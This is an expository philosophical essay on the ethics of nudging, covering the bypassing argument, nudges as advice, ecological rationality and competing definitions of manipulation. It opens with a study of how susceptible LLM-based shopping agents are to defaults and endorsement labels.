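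Researchers can control deliberation more directly in software. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 AI agents each buy six groceries from a simulated shop. These agents are programs built on language models that can operate a website for a user. Half had step-by-step reasoning switched off and half had it set high. When the shop had preselected a product, agents without reasoning accepted it 92% of the time and agents with high reasoning 86%. When a label said that a product had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% and 98% of the time, respectively. Reasoning made agents less likely to accept defaults mainly in larger models, in one case reducing acceptance from 84% to 48%, and made them more likely to follow social endorsement mainly in smaller ones. A satisfaction rating is some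 evidence of quality, so an agent that considers more evidence might well give it more weight. As Halimeh and colleagues say, the parallel with human thinking is only functional, because it concerns how choices change with a setting, not how the agents arrive at them. The results therefore can't show whether nudges depend on System 1 in people.

### Firm preferences and poorer households

According to de Ridder and colleagues, the effect of a nudge depends more on what people already want than on how they are thinking. They suggest that nudges most affect people without a firm preference, because people who firmly oppose what a nudge promotes ignore it and people who firmly favour it would have done the same anyway. In one study, a default that put part of a tax refund into savings failed with people who had already planned to spend the money. In another, a default encouraging people to reuse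 their towels had much less effect on those who cared a lot about the environment, because most of them already intended to do so. Messages about what others did had more influence on people who felt torn or didn't much care about the choice.

This pattern would also explain why stating one's preferences first weakens a default while taking longer does not. Working out what one wants moves a person away from the middle of the curve, but spending another minute on the question may not.

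De Ridder and colleagues go further and say that people cannot be nudged into something they don't want. The evidence is too weak to support this claim. They describe the curve as a hypothesis, and some researchers brought in preferences only afterwards, to explain why a nudge had failed. Most of the experiments also concerned mild and popular aims, such as eating well or using less plastic. Few people strongly object to these aims, so the experiments could hardly show how nudges affect those who do.

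By contrast, one study in the review, a field study of household electricity contracts, found that a default led poorer households to pay more for their electricity than they would have wanted to. Most studies have found that people with less money or education are more likely to keep a default, though a handful have found that people of different backgrounds respond equally to nudges. Nearly all of this evidence comes from defaults with financial consequences, such as pension contributions and green electricity, which usually costs more.

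De Ridder and colleagues know of no evidence that defaults are stronger when people have less mental capacity for deliberating, and the memory task with the dots suggests that they aren't. This counts against the natural explanation that money worries use up that capacity. Poorer households may instead know less about the options, find the choice more complicated, be readier to take the default as expert advice, or put off changing it. Any of these could stop a household from acting on a firm preference. A household that wants the cheapest electricity will stay on an expensive contract if nobody there realises it is expensive, or if they realise but don't get round to switching.

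## Whether nudges bypass reasoning or supply reasons

A default can influence people who are thinking carefully, but this does not show that it gives them a reason. People can deliberate for a week and still be swayed by something irrelevant, or react instantly to excellent evidence, such as the smell of smoke. Defenders of the best-known moral objection to nudges are concerned with reasons rather than speed. They say that nudges change what people do without giving them any reason to do it. Several philosophers have replied that nudges routinely give people reasons.

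### The bypassing argument

A person is autonomous if she governs herself, and many philosophers think this means acting for reasons. The objection then runs as follows:

1. A person is autonomous to the extent that reasons guide what she does.
2. Nudges change what people do through mental processes that do not respond to reasons.
3. So when a nudge changes what a person does, reasons do not guide the change.
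4. So nudges undermine autonomy.

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) defines a reason as a feature of an action that the person herself endorses as making it desirable. A student who takes the carrots because they come first in the cafeteria line would not say that coming first is a point in their favour. Bovens also describes people who add an expensive radio to a new car but would never pay as much for the same radio the next day. When someone points this out, they usually try to become more consistent, either by refusing the radio at the showroom or by deciding that it is worth buying later. Bovens infers that they had been acting on a rule they could not identify with.

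Bovens's standard for autonomous action is demanding. If a dieter puts carrots at the front of her own fridge, he accepts that she set up the fridge autonomously. But he denies that she acts autonomously when she later picks the carrots because they are in front, even though she is doing exactly what she planned.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch are more concerned with control. In passages from their 2010 essay quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they define autonomy as the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer who offers a voluntary pension gives her workers a new option and leaves them to judge it. If she designs the plan around the mistakes she expects them to make, their choices partly reflect her tactics. Hausman and Welch find a hidden influence more troubling in one respect than an open command. A driver who resents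 the seat-belt law still decides to obey it, but a viewer who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message on television has not decided to follow it. They have no such complaint about cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without favouring either option.

The two versions differ when nobody intends the influence. If a kitchen puts the carrots first by chance, Bovens's student is no more autonomous than if it had done so deliberately, but nobody has imposed their will on her. Showing that nudges supply reasons would therefore answer Bovens more fully than it would answer Hausman and Welch, who could still object to how the nudger uses those reasons.

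### Nudges as advice

Neil Levy's *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019) rejects the second premise. For Levy, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action or belief, whether or not the person consciously recognises it. A reasoning mechanism is one whose function is to respond to such considerations according to their actual force. It keeps this function even when it goes wrong, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

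Levy thinks that defaults, frames and prominent positions usually work as implicit recommendations, and that it is rational to take advice from people who know more. One of his examples is an experiment with lung specialists. When the researchers described a patient, 54% of the specialists ordered a CT scan. When they added that someone had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, because the patient's condition was the same in both cases. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

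Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when this reply works. If a person notices some cue in favour of an option, then

odds that the option is good, after the cue = odds before × (chance of the cue if the option is good ÷ chance of the cue if it is bad).

The table applies the rule to three people who start out thinking an option is equally likely to be good or bad. The probabilities in the table are invented.

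| Cue | Chance if good | Chance if bad | Ratio | Probability that the option is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A colleague has ordered the scan** | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| **A lottery put the candidate first of five** | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| **A shop displays a snack where it puts its most profitable goods** | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 33% |

The colleague's order is a reason to go ahead with the scan, the candidate's position is not a reason for any choice, and the snack's position is a reason to look elsewhere. If people treat all three cues as recommendations, they reason well about the scan, but they favor the candidate for no reason and favor the snack when they have reason to look elsewhere.

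### Ballots, defaults and shelves

Ballot order is the hardest case for Levy. Candidates listed first gain a small advantage, although officials usually order the names alphabetically or by lot. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters must number every candidate, some number them from top to bottom. One estimate puts this "donkey vote" at 0.7% of all votes, enough to decide some seats. The philosopher John Doris uses ballot order as a leading example of behaviour that reasons do not guide.

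Levy answers that voters probably take first place on the ballot as a recommendation. They do so through a reasoning mechanism, which goes wrong here because nobody is recommending anything. He adds that the effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, so voters with better information seem to use it.

This defends the mechanism of trusting whatever comes first, which may serve people well elsewhere, but it does not justify the vote. Being listed first by lottery gives voters no reason to prefer a candidate. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, adds that Levy needs to say more about what these mechanisms are before he can say when they misfire, because calling them fast and effortless describes only their symptoms. For example, an advertisement can make it salient that attractive people smoke. Without a fuller account, it is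 hard to tell whether a smoker who responds to it has a reasoning mechanism that is misfiring or is not reasoning at all.

Levy can reply that slow thinking also goes wrong when a person is told falsehoods. A lie gives its victim a bad reason rather than bypassing her reasoning, and he thinks a bad nudge does the same. But the victim of a lie can usually say what convinced her, and would defend it as a reason. Few voters would defend their choice by saying that the candidate was listed first. The exceptions are voters who do not care who wins and number the list from the top to save time, which is a reason but has nothing to do with the candidates.

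Levy's account fits many defaults better. People infer advice from them, and the advice is worth having if an informed and well-meaning person chose the default. But advice cannot explain the effect of the Afghan savings default, because a lottery set it. Levy also suggests that distracted people should rely more on recommendations, since they are temporarily less able to judge for themselves. That is sensible, but the participants who had to remember a pattern of dots did not rely more on the landlord's pre-ticked list.

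The claim that nudges give hidden advice is weakest when a nudge only rearranges the options. Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, imagines a prison cafeteria that puts its healthiest food at eye level. He accepts that the staff express a recommendation by doing so, but doubts that prisoners recognise it. To recognise advice, a person must be sensitive to whether anyone is giving it. Douglas compares a prisoner who lacks this sensitivity to someone who, whenever she finds a receipt on the pavement, assumes that a stranger dropped it to recommend the shop. Even if a stranger once did so, she would be right only by luck.

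Douglas cites an experiment in which Floor Kroese and colleagues moved healthy food to a more prominent place. Only 3 of 91 customers correctly identified the nudge afterwards, and it worked equally well whether or not the researchers had disclosed their motive. Douglas argues that if customers had been following advice, learning that it was advice should have strengthened the effect. The result is suggestive but not decisive, because customers may already have assumed that the shop meant well, or the notice may have persuaded some and annoyed others. A better test would tell customers that a lottery had decided where the food went. Customers who still chose whatever was most prominent could not be following a recommendation.

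Even a cue that carries information may not settle the dispute. Parmer imagines that, unknown to voters, the better candidates really do tend to be listed first on the ballot. A candidate's place on the ballot would then be a reason to vote for her by Levy's definition, but not by Bovens's, because the voters would not endorse it as one. Parmer partly agrees with Bovens, arguing that a rule that seems arbitrary to the person using it may not be a good rule for her to reason with, even if it leads to good choices. Bovens and Levy can therefore agree about how a voter made her choice and still disagree about whether she governed herself.

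### Nudges to reason

Some nudges are meant to improve people's reasoning instead of steering them to an option. Levy's earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), calls these "nudges to reason" and defines them as nudges that make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, a voter who ignores a climate scientist might listen to the same findings from a politician in her own party. Levy argues that at least some of these nudges don't bypass our capacity to deliberate, because they appeal to mechanisms that are part of it.

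Keeling, in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, objects that Levy has not shown that nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy replies in *Nudges to reason* (2018) that Keeling shows at most that these nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. The concession matters because a government could find trusted messengers for the evidence that favours its policy and leave the contrary evidence to people whom voters ignore. Each message would make voters more responsive to genuine evidence, but the government would still have chosen which evidence reached them. Ordinary argument can be selective in the same way, however, as when a barrister presents only the evidence that helps her client. Keeling's objection therefore gives us grounds to examine how people use these nudges, but not to think that the nudges bypass reasoning.

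### Heuristics in the right environment

The second premise of the bypassing argument is plausible partly because psychologists have often linked heuristics to mistakes. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2015) argues that this link is misleading. A heuristic is "ecologically rational" if it suits the environment in which a person uses it. Calculation gives the best answer in roulette, where every outcome and probability is known. In most of life people do not have this information, and a simple rule may do better than calculation.

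His example is investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the best mixture of assets, but when he invested for his own retirement he split his money equally between the options. To use his method with *N* assets, an investor must estimate the average return of each one, how much each varies and how each pair moves together. That makes

*N* + *N*(*N* + 1)/2 estimates, or 25 + 325 = 350 for 25 assets.

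Splitting money equally among the options requires no estimates from past data. When such data are scarce, errors in the estimates can outweigh the gains from a method that relies on them. In one comparison, the equal split did better in six of seven investment situations. Gigerenzer expects it to do best when markets are unstable, there are many options and there are few data. He does not oppose all nudges, but he rejects the idea that governments need them because people are irrational.

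But if how well a heuristic works depends on the environment, whoever arranges the environment has some power over how well it works. An employee who splits her savings equally among the funds her employer offers will hold 80% in shares if there are four share funds and one bond fund, but 20% if there is one share fund and four bond funds. She follows the same rule in both cases, and she may not notice that her employer's choice of funds determines how much risk she takes.

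Andreas Schmidt, who co-wrote *The ethics of nudging*, uses the idea of ecological rationality to defend nudges. As Douglas explains, Schmidt counts a decision as rational to the extent that the person's way of deciding reliably achieves her ends in that type of environment. The decision need not be slow, conscious or based on all the available information. Douglas uses this account to distinguish two complaints. A nudge harnesses irrationality if it works through an irrational process, and it subverts rationality if it leaves the person deciding less rationally than she otherwise would. A nudge could harness irrationality without subverting rationality if it redirected a bad habit that would have influenced her anyway. Schmidt argues that many nudges do neither, and instead support people's rational agency by fitting the environment to the way they decide. If a prisoner wants to live to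 see his grandchildren and tends to take whatever food is at eye level, putting salad there makes his habit serve that goal better.

Schmidt's defence of nudges depends on what the person being nudged wants. Bovens mentions a person who values the life of a glutton, and moving the salad makes his usual way of choosing food a worse guide for him. The defence therefore works only when the choice architect knows people's goals or can safely guess them.

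Even a nudge that helps someone achieve her ends may not treat her as a rational agent. Douglas notes Grant Rozeboom's argument that such a nudge may fail to recognise her authority to decide. A secretary who quietly corrects his employer's instructions may save her from mistakes, but she could reasonably complain that the instructions were hers to give.

### The thirst drug

Douglas's main objection is that Schmidt's and Levy's defences would also apply to cases they should not cover. In his imaginary prison, the cafeteria is so cool that prisoners drink too little. The staff spray the air with the hormone that the body produces when it is short of water. This makes the prisoners thirsty, and some of them take a cup of water they would not otherwise have taken. The staff explain what they are doing and why, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat.

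The spray passes Schmidt's tests. Thirst generally leads people to drink when they need to, so it is not an irrational process, and the drug makes it serve the prisoners' health better. The spray also passes the version of Levy's test that Douglas finds most plausible, provided it works best on the most dehydrated prisoners. The staff use it because they think the prisoners have a reason to drink, and the prisoners' response would then track how strong that reason is. Yet it seems wrong to say that the staff treat the prisoners as rational agents.

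A defender of nudges could say that the spray is different because it acts on the body's chemistry. But nudges and advice also act on the body, since light has to strike the eye before anyone sees a salad, and spoken advice has to move the eardrum. The defender could instead say that only the last step before the decision matters. The spray would then be acceptable if the prisoners felt thirsty, thought about it and decided to drink, but Douglas thinks this would not remove the problem.

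He thinks a more promising objection is that the spray gives no reasons. A cook who tells prisoners that spinach is full of vitamins gives them a reason to eat it, unlike one who sprays them with a hormone. But moving the spinach to eye level does not obviously give them a reason either, so anyone who rejects the spray on this ground may have to reject some standard nudges as well.

The question matters in practice because courts in some American states and European countries can impose drugs that suppress sexual or addictive desires as part of a sentence. Douglas asks defenders of nudges either to explain why giving people such drugs fails to treat them as rational or to accept that, with some of the drugs, it does not. He does not conclude that imposing them is acceptable.

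Defenders of nudges may have a third option, which is to condemn the spray without giving up their claims about rationality. Douglas acknowledges that the spray could also wrong the prisoners by violating their right to control their own bodies. If the staff instead hung up a picture of a cold glass of water that made everyone just as thirsty, this would seem far less objectionable, although it would produce the same feeling for the same purpose. If so, much of what is wrong with the spray is that it enters the prisoners' bodies without their consent.

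### Steering people who reason well

Parmer thinks the debate goes wrong by treating nudging as a single event. He divides it into three parts:

- A *nudge* is a feature of a situation that makes it possible for someone to use a heuristic she is disposed to use.
- She is *nudged* when something triggers that disposition.
- She performs a *nudged action* when she acts on it.

Suppose an employee follows the rule "if you do not know enough to choose, do nothing". A preselected pension lets her follow this rule, so it is a nudge. She is nudged when she concludes that she does not know enough about pensions, and she performs the nudged action when she leaves the form alone. If she instead remembers, after reaching that conclusion, that a friend warned her about the fund, and she opts out, she was nudged but did not perform the nudged action.

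The gap between the second and third parts leaves room for reasoning. According to Parmer, a person can reason well while she is nudged if her heuristic is a good rule for the situation and she can drop it when she sees a stronger opposing reason or a reason to disregard the rule altogether. For example, it is usually sensible to believe experts, but not an expert who says that smoking is harmless and is paid by a cigarette company.

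Parmer knew of no direct test of whether such reasons interrupt a nudge. The light-bulb experiment, in which people listed opposing reasons first, suggests that they can, but merely telling people to think carefully did not weaken the landlord's default. People may be able to override a nudge without thinking of a reason to.

A nudge can meet both of Parmer's conditions and still be objectionable. He describes a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks at the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, beside the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough. A customer who will accept anything she rates 6 out of 10 or higher will take a 6 at the door and never look at the 9 by the till. Her rule is reasonable, because it is rarely worth searching a whole shop for a snack, but she would abandon it if she suspected a trick. The grocer relies on her reasoning this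 way and not suspecting one.

Parmer concludes that the grocer manipulates his customers by using their ability to guide themselves. The bypassing argument cannot explain what the grocer does wrong, because he does not bypass their reasoning. He has not lied to them either, since the snack at the door is good enough. Hausman and Welch's complaint that the customers' choices reflect his tactics as well as their own judgment fits the case better. A surgeon could use the heart patient's good sense in the same way. The patient may reasonably take the surgeon's reassuring figure as a sign that he recommends the operation, and he may have chosen that figure because he knew she would.

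## What counts as manipulation, and whether any choice design is neutral

Parmer calls the grocer a manipulator even though his customers reason sensibly. Philosophers agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is, and so about which nudges are manipulative. Some defenders of nudges think they can avoid this dispute. They argue that every way of presenting options influences people, so choosing the influence on purpose adds no wrong.

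Three well-meant cases show where the definitions differ. A surgeon gives the heart patient only the survival rate, because he thinks the operation is best for her and knows this figure is more likely to persuade her. An employer enrols new workers in a pension at 3% of pay and explains this in a plain letter, expecting most of them to do nothing. A cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level because diners then take more of it.

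### Bypassing reason

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The clearest examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined. But a strict reading of this definition leaves out most everyday manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics such as guilt trips, nagging and threats to sulk, none of which stops the other person from deliberating. The surgeon's figure doesn't either, since the patient may think about it for days. On this reading, the employer manipulates only workers who never think about the pension, and the manager manipulates only diners who pick up fruit without thinking.

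A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a person's deliberation as manipulation. This includes the surgeon's wording, unless it gives the patient information that the death rate would not. But it also includes dressing up for a job interview, which is little evidence of how an applicant usually looks, and asking a bully to imagine being bullied. Hardly anyone would call either manipulation. Someone could reply that appeals to feeling are sometimes rational, but they would then have to say which ones, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

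Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others even by giving them good reasons. Suppose a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticises other people for lying. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She reasoned well and had good grounds for trusting him, but if she later read about the plan in his diary, she could fairly say that he had been manipulating her. Gorin explains that manipulators choose reasons for their effect rather than their quality, so they use good reasons when those work best.

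A critic could answer that the woman did get something wrong, because she thought the man was helping her for her own sake. But her mistake was about his motives and did not come from faulty reasoning. The case therefore suggests that manipulators conceal something, not that they bypass or damage reason.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person is not aware of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become aware of it. The surgeon's choice of figure probably qualifies, because the patient is unlikely to notice that the wording is affecting her. The placement of the fruit probably qualifies too, since hardly any customers noticed the nudge in the experiment by Kroese and colleagues. The pension default does not qualify if the letter is plain, although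 workers may underestimate how long they will stay with the default.

Much ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip or a friend's nagging, is not hidden. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield suggest that the manipulator hides his intention. That fits the man who was preparing his lie, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, because they know exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

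### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and less important things should not get too much attention. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

The ideals in Noggle's account are the influencer's own, so a doctor who sincerely but wrongly thinks a mole is dangerous does not manipulate his patient by frightening him about it. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard, under which the doctor's sincerity would not settle whether he manipulated the patient.

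On Noggle's version, whether the surgeon tricks the patient depends on what he thinks she ought to feel. If he believes the risk deserves more worry than she will feel after hearing the survival rate, he is tricking her. If he believes the death rate would frighten her out of proportion, he is trying to bring her feelings closer to the facts. In *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, the philosopher Samuel Director argues that the surgeon does not trick her, because trickery means causing a false belief and the surgeon causes a true one, that the operation is right for her. But this definition leaves out emotion and attention, which the wording most obviously affects.

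The employer is not tricking anyone, unless he chose 3% to limit his own matching payments and lets workers take it as advice. The cafeteria manager is harder to classify. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that such a manager wants diners to eat well and is not trying to give anyone a faulty belief or desire, so if they choose fruit for a poor reason, that is only a side effect.

Nagging and sulking look more like pressure than trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who agrees to take a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. They place this kind of manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion. None of the three test cases fits the pressure account well. Refusing the operation has the same consequences whichever figure the patient hears, and nobody scolds a diner who takes cake. The default could put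 pressure on employees if the employer made the opt-out form long enough. Director says framing seems manipulative on the pressure account, but he does not say what pressure the wording exerts.

Most writers on pressure think that it is only one form of manipulation, so they can accept trickery as another. The combined definition covers more cases but does not explain what the two have in common. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that both work by inducing mistakes. On this view, a person who gives in to pressure acts against her better judgment, like a mother who buys the phone while thinking that she shouldn't. The account would also cover an employer who relies on workers to keep putting off a form they have decided to send. But giving in is not always a mistake, since the mother may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

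### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks other accounts of manipulation wrongly focus on what manipulators intend rather than what they neglect. On his view, a person manipulates someone by choosing a way to influence them without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. One of his examples is a politician who has no interest in the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that will get her elected. She neither tricks nor pressures the voters, but she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better.

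Because the account does not require an intention to mislead, it can also explain how software might manipulate people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a program that tests versions of a web page and keeps the most effective one may produce designs we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The program has no intentions, but its designers may have failed to check how it gets its results.

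On this view, the surgeon, the employer and the manager are all manipulators, since each chose his method because it works. The verdict on each would change with his motive. If the employer had picked 3% to tell workers what suits most people in their position, he would have been giving them a reason to stay. Two employers could send identical letters with identical effects, and only one would be a manipulator. That is plausible if manipulation is a fault in the person who does it, but it gives workers no way to tell which kind of employer they have.

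The account is also very broad. It implies that a host manipulates his guests if he dims the lights to relax them without asking whether dim light gives them a reason to relax. Either manipulation can be harmless, or the definition needs narrowing.

### Sunstein's definition

Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with Thaler, returned to the charge of manipulation in a 2025 book. Its opening chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, though he does not think one definition covers every case. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he demonstrated manipulation by telling his interviewer how sad he would be if people disliked the book, and mentioning his two children and two dogs.

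Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice, but it also leaves much to judgment. Suppose officials warn that ignoring their advice will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein counts this as mildly manipulative. But he thinks officials are probably not manipulating people when they stress what households lose by wasting energy instead of what they would gain by saving it, because people can still assess the overall effect.

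The survival rate is more like the energy message, because the patient can subtract it from 100 to get the death rate, whereas nobody can work out the size of a risk from the word "triple". Sunstein also thinks that nudges in general are not manipulative, which favours the employer and the cafeteria manager.

Few of these philosophers discuss all three cases, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

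| Manipulation is ... | Survival rate | Pension default | Fruit at eye level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bypassing reason, read strictly** | No | Only for workers who never think about it | Only for diners who choose without thinking |
| **Any non-rational influence** | Yes, unless the wording is informative | Yes, unless it works as advice | Yes, unless it works as advice |
| **Hidden influence** | Yes | No, if the letter is plain | Yes |
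| **Trickery** | Only if the surgeon thinks she should worry more | No | Probably not |
| **Pressure** | No | Only if opting out is hard | No |
| **Indifference to reasons** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Disrespect for deliberation** | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The accounts differ most on the surgeon's case. He tells the patient nothing false and leaves her free to refuse, but he chooses his words for their effect on her. This tends not to count as manipulation under accounts based on the patient's opportunity to reason, but it tends to count under those based on how he treats her or what she fails to notice.

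### A right not to be manipulated

Sunstein argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025) that people have a moral right against manipulation. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he gives two grounds for thinking it wrong. The first, from Kant's ethics, is that manipulators, like liars, insult people's dignity and take away their agency. The second, based on welfare, is that an outsider who replaces people's choices with his own is likely to choose worse, because they usually know more about their own lives than he does.

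These grounds may no longer support the same conclusion when the manipulator is well informed and kind. Sunstein acknowledges that the rule against manipulation can then lead to serious errors about welfare. A surgeon who knows what his patient wants from life may improve her prospects by manipulating her, but the manipulation may still insult her.

A legal right not to be manipulated is harder to defend than a moral one. Advertisers, politicians, friends and parents all manipulate people at times, and a law against manipulation as such would be vague and would forbid too much. Sunstein would have the law begin with the worst practices, which he compares to theft. His examples include hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. Another practice of this kind, described in his *Manipulation*, is a hotel's advertising a room for $200 a night and adding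 $90 in compulsory fees. The employer also takes people's money without being asked, but he pays it into their own pensions.

### Is any presentation neutral?

Thaler and Sunstein compare choice architects to ordinary architects. A building must have some shape, and a cafeteria must put something at eye level. They conclude that no design is "neutral" and that opposition to nudges is therefore a "literal non-starter". Sunstein (2025) still maintains in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, although people can reasonably object to particular nudges.

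Three claims are easily confused here:

- No design is without effect.
- No designer can avoid responsibility for the effect.
- A designer who chooses the effect deliberately does no wrong.

The claim that every design has an effect is largely true, at least when somebody has to present the options. The surgeon must give one figure, the other, or both in some order. But many nudges are added to choices that people could have made without them. Opower did not have to send households letters about their neighbours' energy use, and a charity can ask for a donation without mentioning $400.

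It is also plausible that designers are responsible for effects they know about. If the manager learns that diners take whatever is at eye level, leaving the cakes there is also a decision. But his responsibility gives diners more reason to question what he decides, and it does not show that any decision he makes is acceptable.

Hansen and Jespersen think the argument fails because it ignores intention. They say that someone who rearranges food to change what people eat must be able to justify both the aim and the method, unlike a cook who happens to put the cakes first. Otherwise, they argue, a killer could defend himself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The analogy shows that an outcome's being inevitable does not entitle anyone to bring it about, but it does not show that nudging is wrong, because the killer's victim loses years of life and the diner may lose nothing.

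Defenders of nudges often say that people can always choose otherwise. Hansen and Jespersen find this inconsistent. Policymakers turn to nudges because people often fail to act on their considered preferences, so they cannot also assume the same people will find it easy to resist a nudge.

### The crowded subway

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers the neutrality argument with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones had no right to bump his rival off the train, even though some bumping was inevitable.

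Director answers that Jones is at fault for harming his rival. If he has to bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or in a way that helps, so the example shows only that we should not nudge people into harm. Director accepts for the sake of argument that framing is manipulative and that manipulation always has something wrong with it. But if the surgeon will manipulate the patient whichever figure he gives, this wrong cannot help him to choose between them. Let *m* be the wrong of manipulating her, and let *s* and *d* stand for everything else that counts against giving the survival rate and the death rate. The difference between the two is

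(*m* + *s*) − (*m* + *d*) = *s* − *d*.

Since *m* drops out, he should give whichever figure is better for her in other respects. If the operation would achieve what she wants, he should give the survival rate.

The subtraction is correct, but it assumes that *m* is the same on both sides and that the surgeon has no third option. Both assumptions are doubtful. Another surgeon might give the survival rate because it is the figure in the hospital leaflet. He would influence his patients just as much, but he would not have picked the figure to get their agreement. If manipulation requires an intention to influence, as Sunstein holds, then a surgeon can avoid manipulating his patients even though he cannot avoid influencing them. Director could reply that a surgeon who has read about framing can no longer choose innocently. But foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. A doctor who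 prescribes a painkiller knows that it will make the patient drowsy, but does not prescribe it for that reason.

The surgeon could also give both figures. Director objects that whichever figure came first would have more influence, and he doubts that doctors can remove such effects. He may be right that some influence would remain, but he does not show that it would be as large as the effect of leaving one figure out. His argument excuses only the influence that the surgeon cannot avoid.

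We can separate harm from intention by changing the subway example. Suppose Jones sees that a dozing passenger is about to miss his stop, and uses the crush to push him out onto the platform. The passenger is better off, but he might reasonably ask why Jones did not just wake him. If there had been no time to wake him, the passenger would have little to complain about. Director's argument is therefore strongest when the surgeon has no better way of speaking to the patient, and weakest when he has one but chooses another because it is effective.

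### Active choice and random order

A designer can avoid setting a default by making people choose. An employer who requires each new worker to tick "join" or "do not join" does not have to guess what a blank form means. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment on organ donation, people who had to choose without a default agreed to donate almost as often as people who were donors unless they opted out, and far more often than people who had to opt in. This suggests that the opt-in default held back many people who would have said yes if asked.

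Making people choose is not neutral either. It takes time, it forces a decision on people who would rather leave it to someone else, and the form must still list one answer first. It also cannot undo an earlier influence. The Afghan employees who had started with savings deductions were still more likely to save when they later had to choose.

Randomising the order deals with a different problem. Suppose 1,000 people vote, of whom 485 prefer Ann, 495 prefer Bill and 20 mark whichever name comes first. The winner depends on how officials order the names on the ballots.

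| | Votes for Ann | Votes for Bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann first on every ballot** | 485 + 20 = 505 | 495 |
| **Each name first on half the ballots** | 485 + 10 = 495 | 495 + 10 = 505 |

In the second row, the 20 voters are split evenly between the two kinds of ballot, so the candidate with more supporters wins. Drawing lots once and printing every ballot the same way would not ensure this, because one candidate would get all 20 votes by luck. Mixing the ballots cancels the effect of order on the total, but each of the 20 still votes for whoever comes first.

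Random order suits elections better than surgery. A surgeon who tossed a coin to decide which figure to give would no longer be steering patients, but half of them would hear only the alarming figure, and it would not help them that the other half heard the other one. Randomising also gives up a benefit if one order is clearly better for people. A manager who shuffled the food every morning would treat fruit and cake alike, which his diners may not want.

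### How wrong manipulation is

Almost no philosopher thinks that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. Noggle imagines an interrogator who could manipulate a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and it is hard to believe that he should let it explode instead. Two weaker positions are more common. Some philosophers hold that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh it. Others hold that it is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong, but in some situations the presumption fails and nothing counts against it.

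The two positions differ on what to do when there is an honest alternative. If manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, an interrogator who could learn the location just as quickly by reasoning with the terrorist ought to do so. If the presumption that manipulation is wrong fails in this case, he has no moral reason to prefer the honest method.

Marcia Baron combines the two. A footballer who feints to send a defender the wrong way needs no excuse, because trickery is part of the game. Outside such settings, manipulation is wrong, but a good enough purpose can outweigh that wrong. This fits another of Noggle's examples, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision probably does the right thing, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

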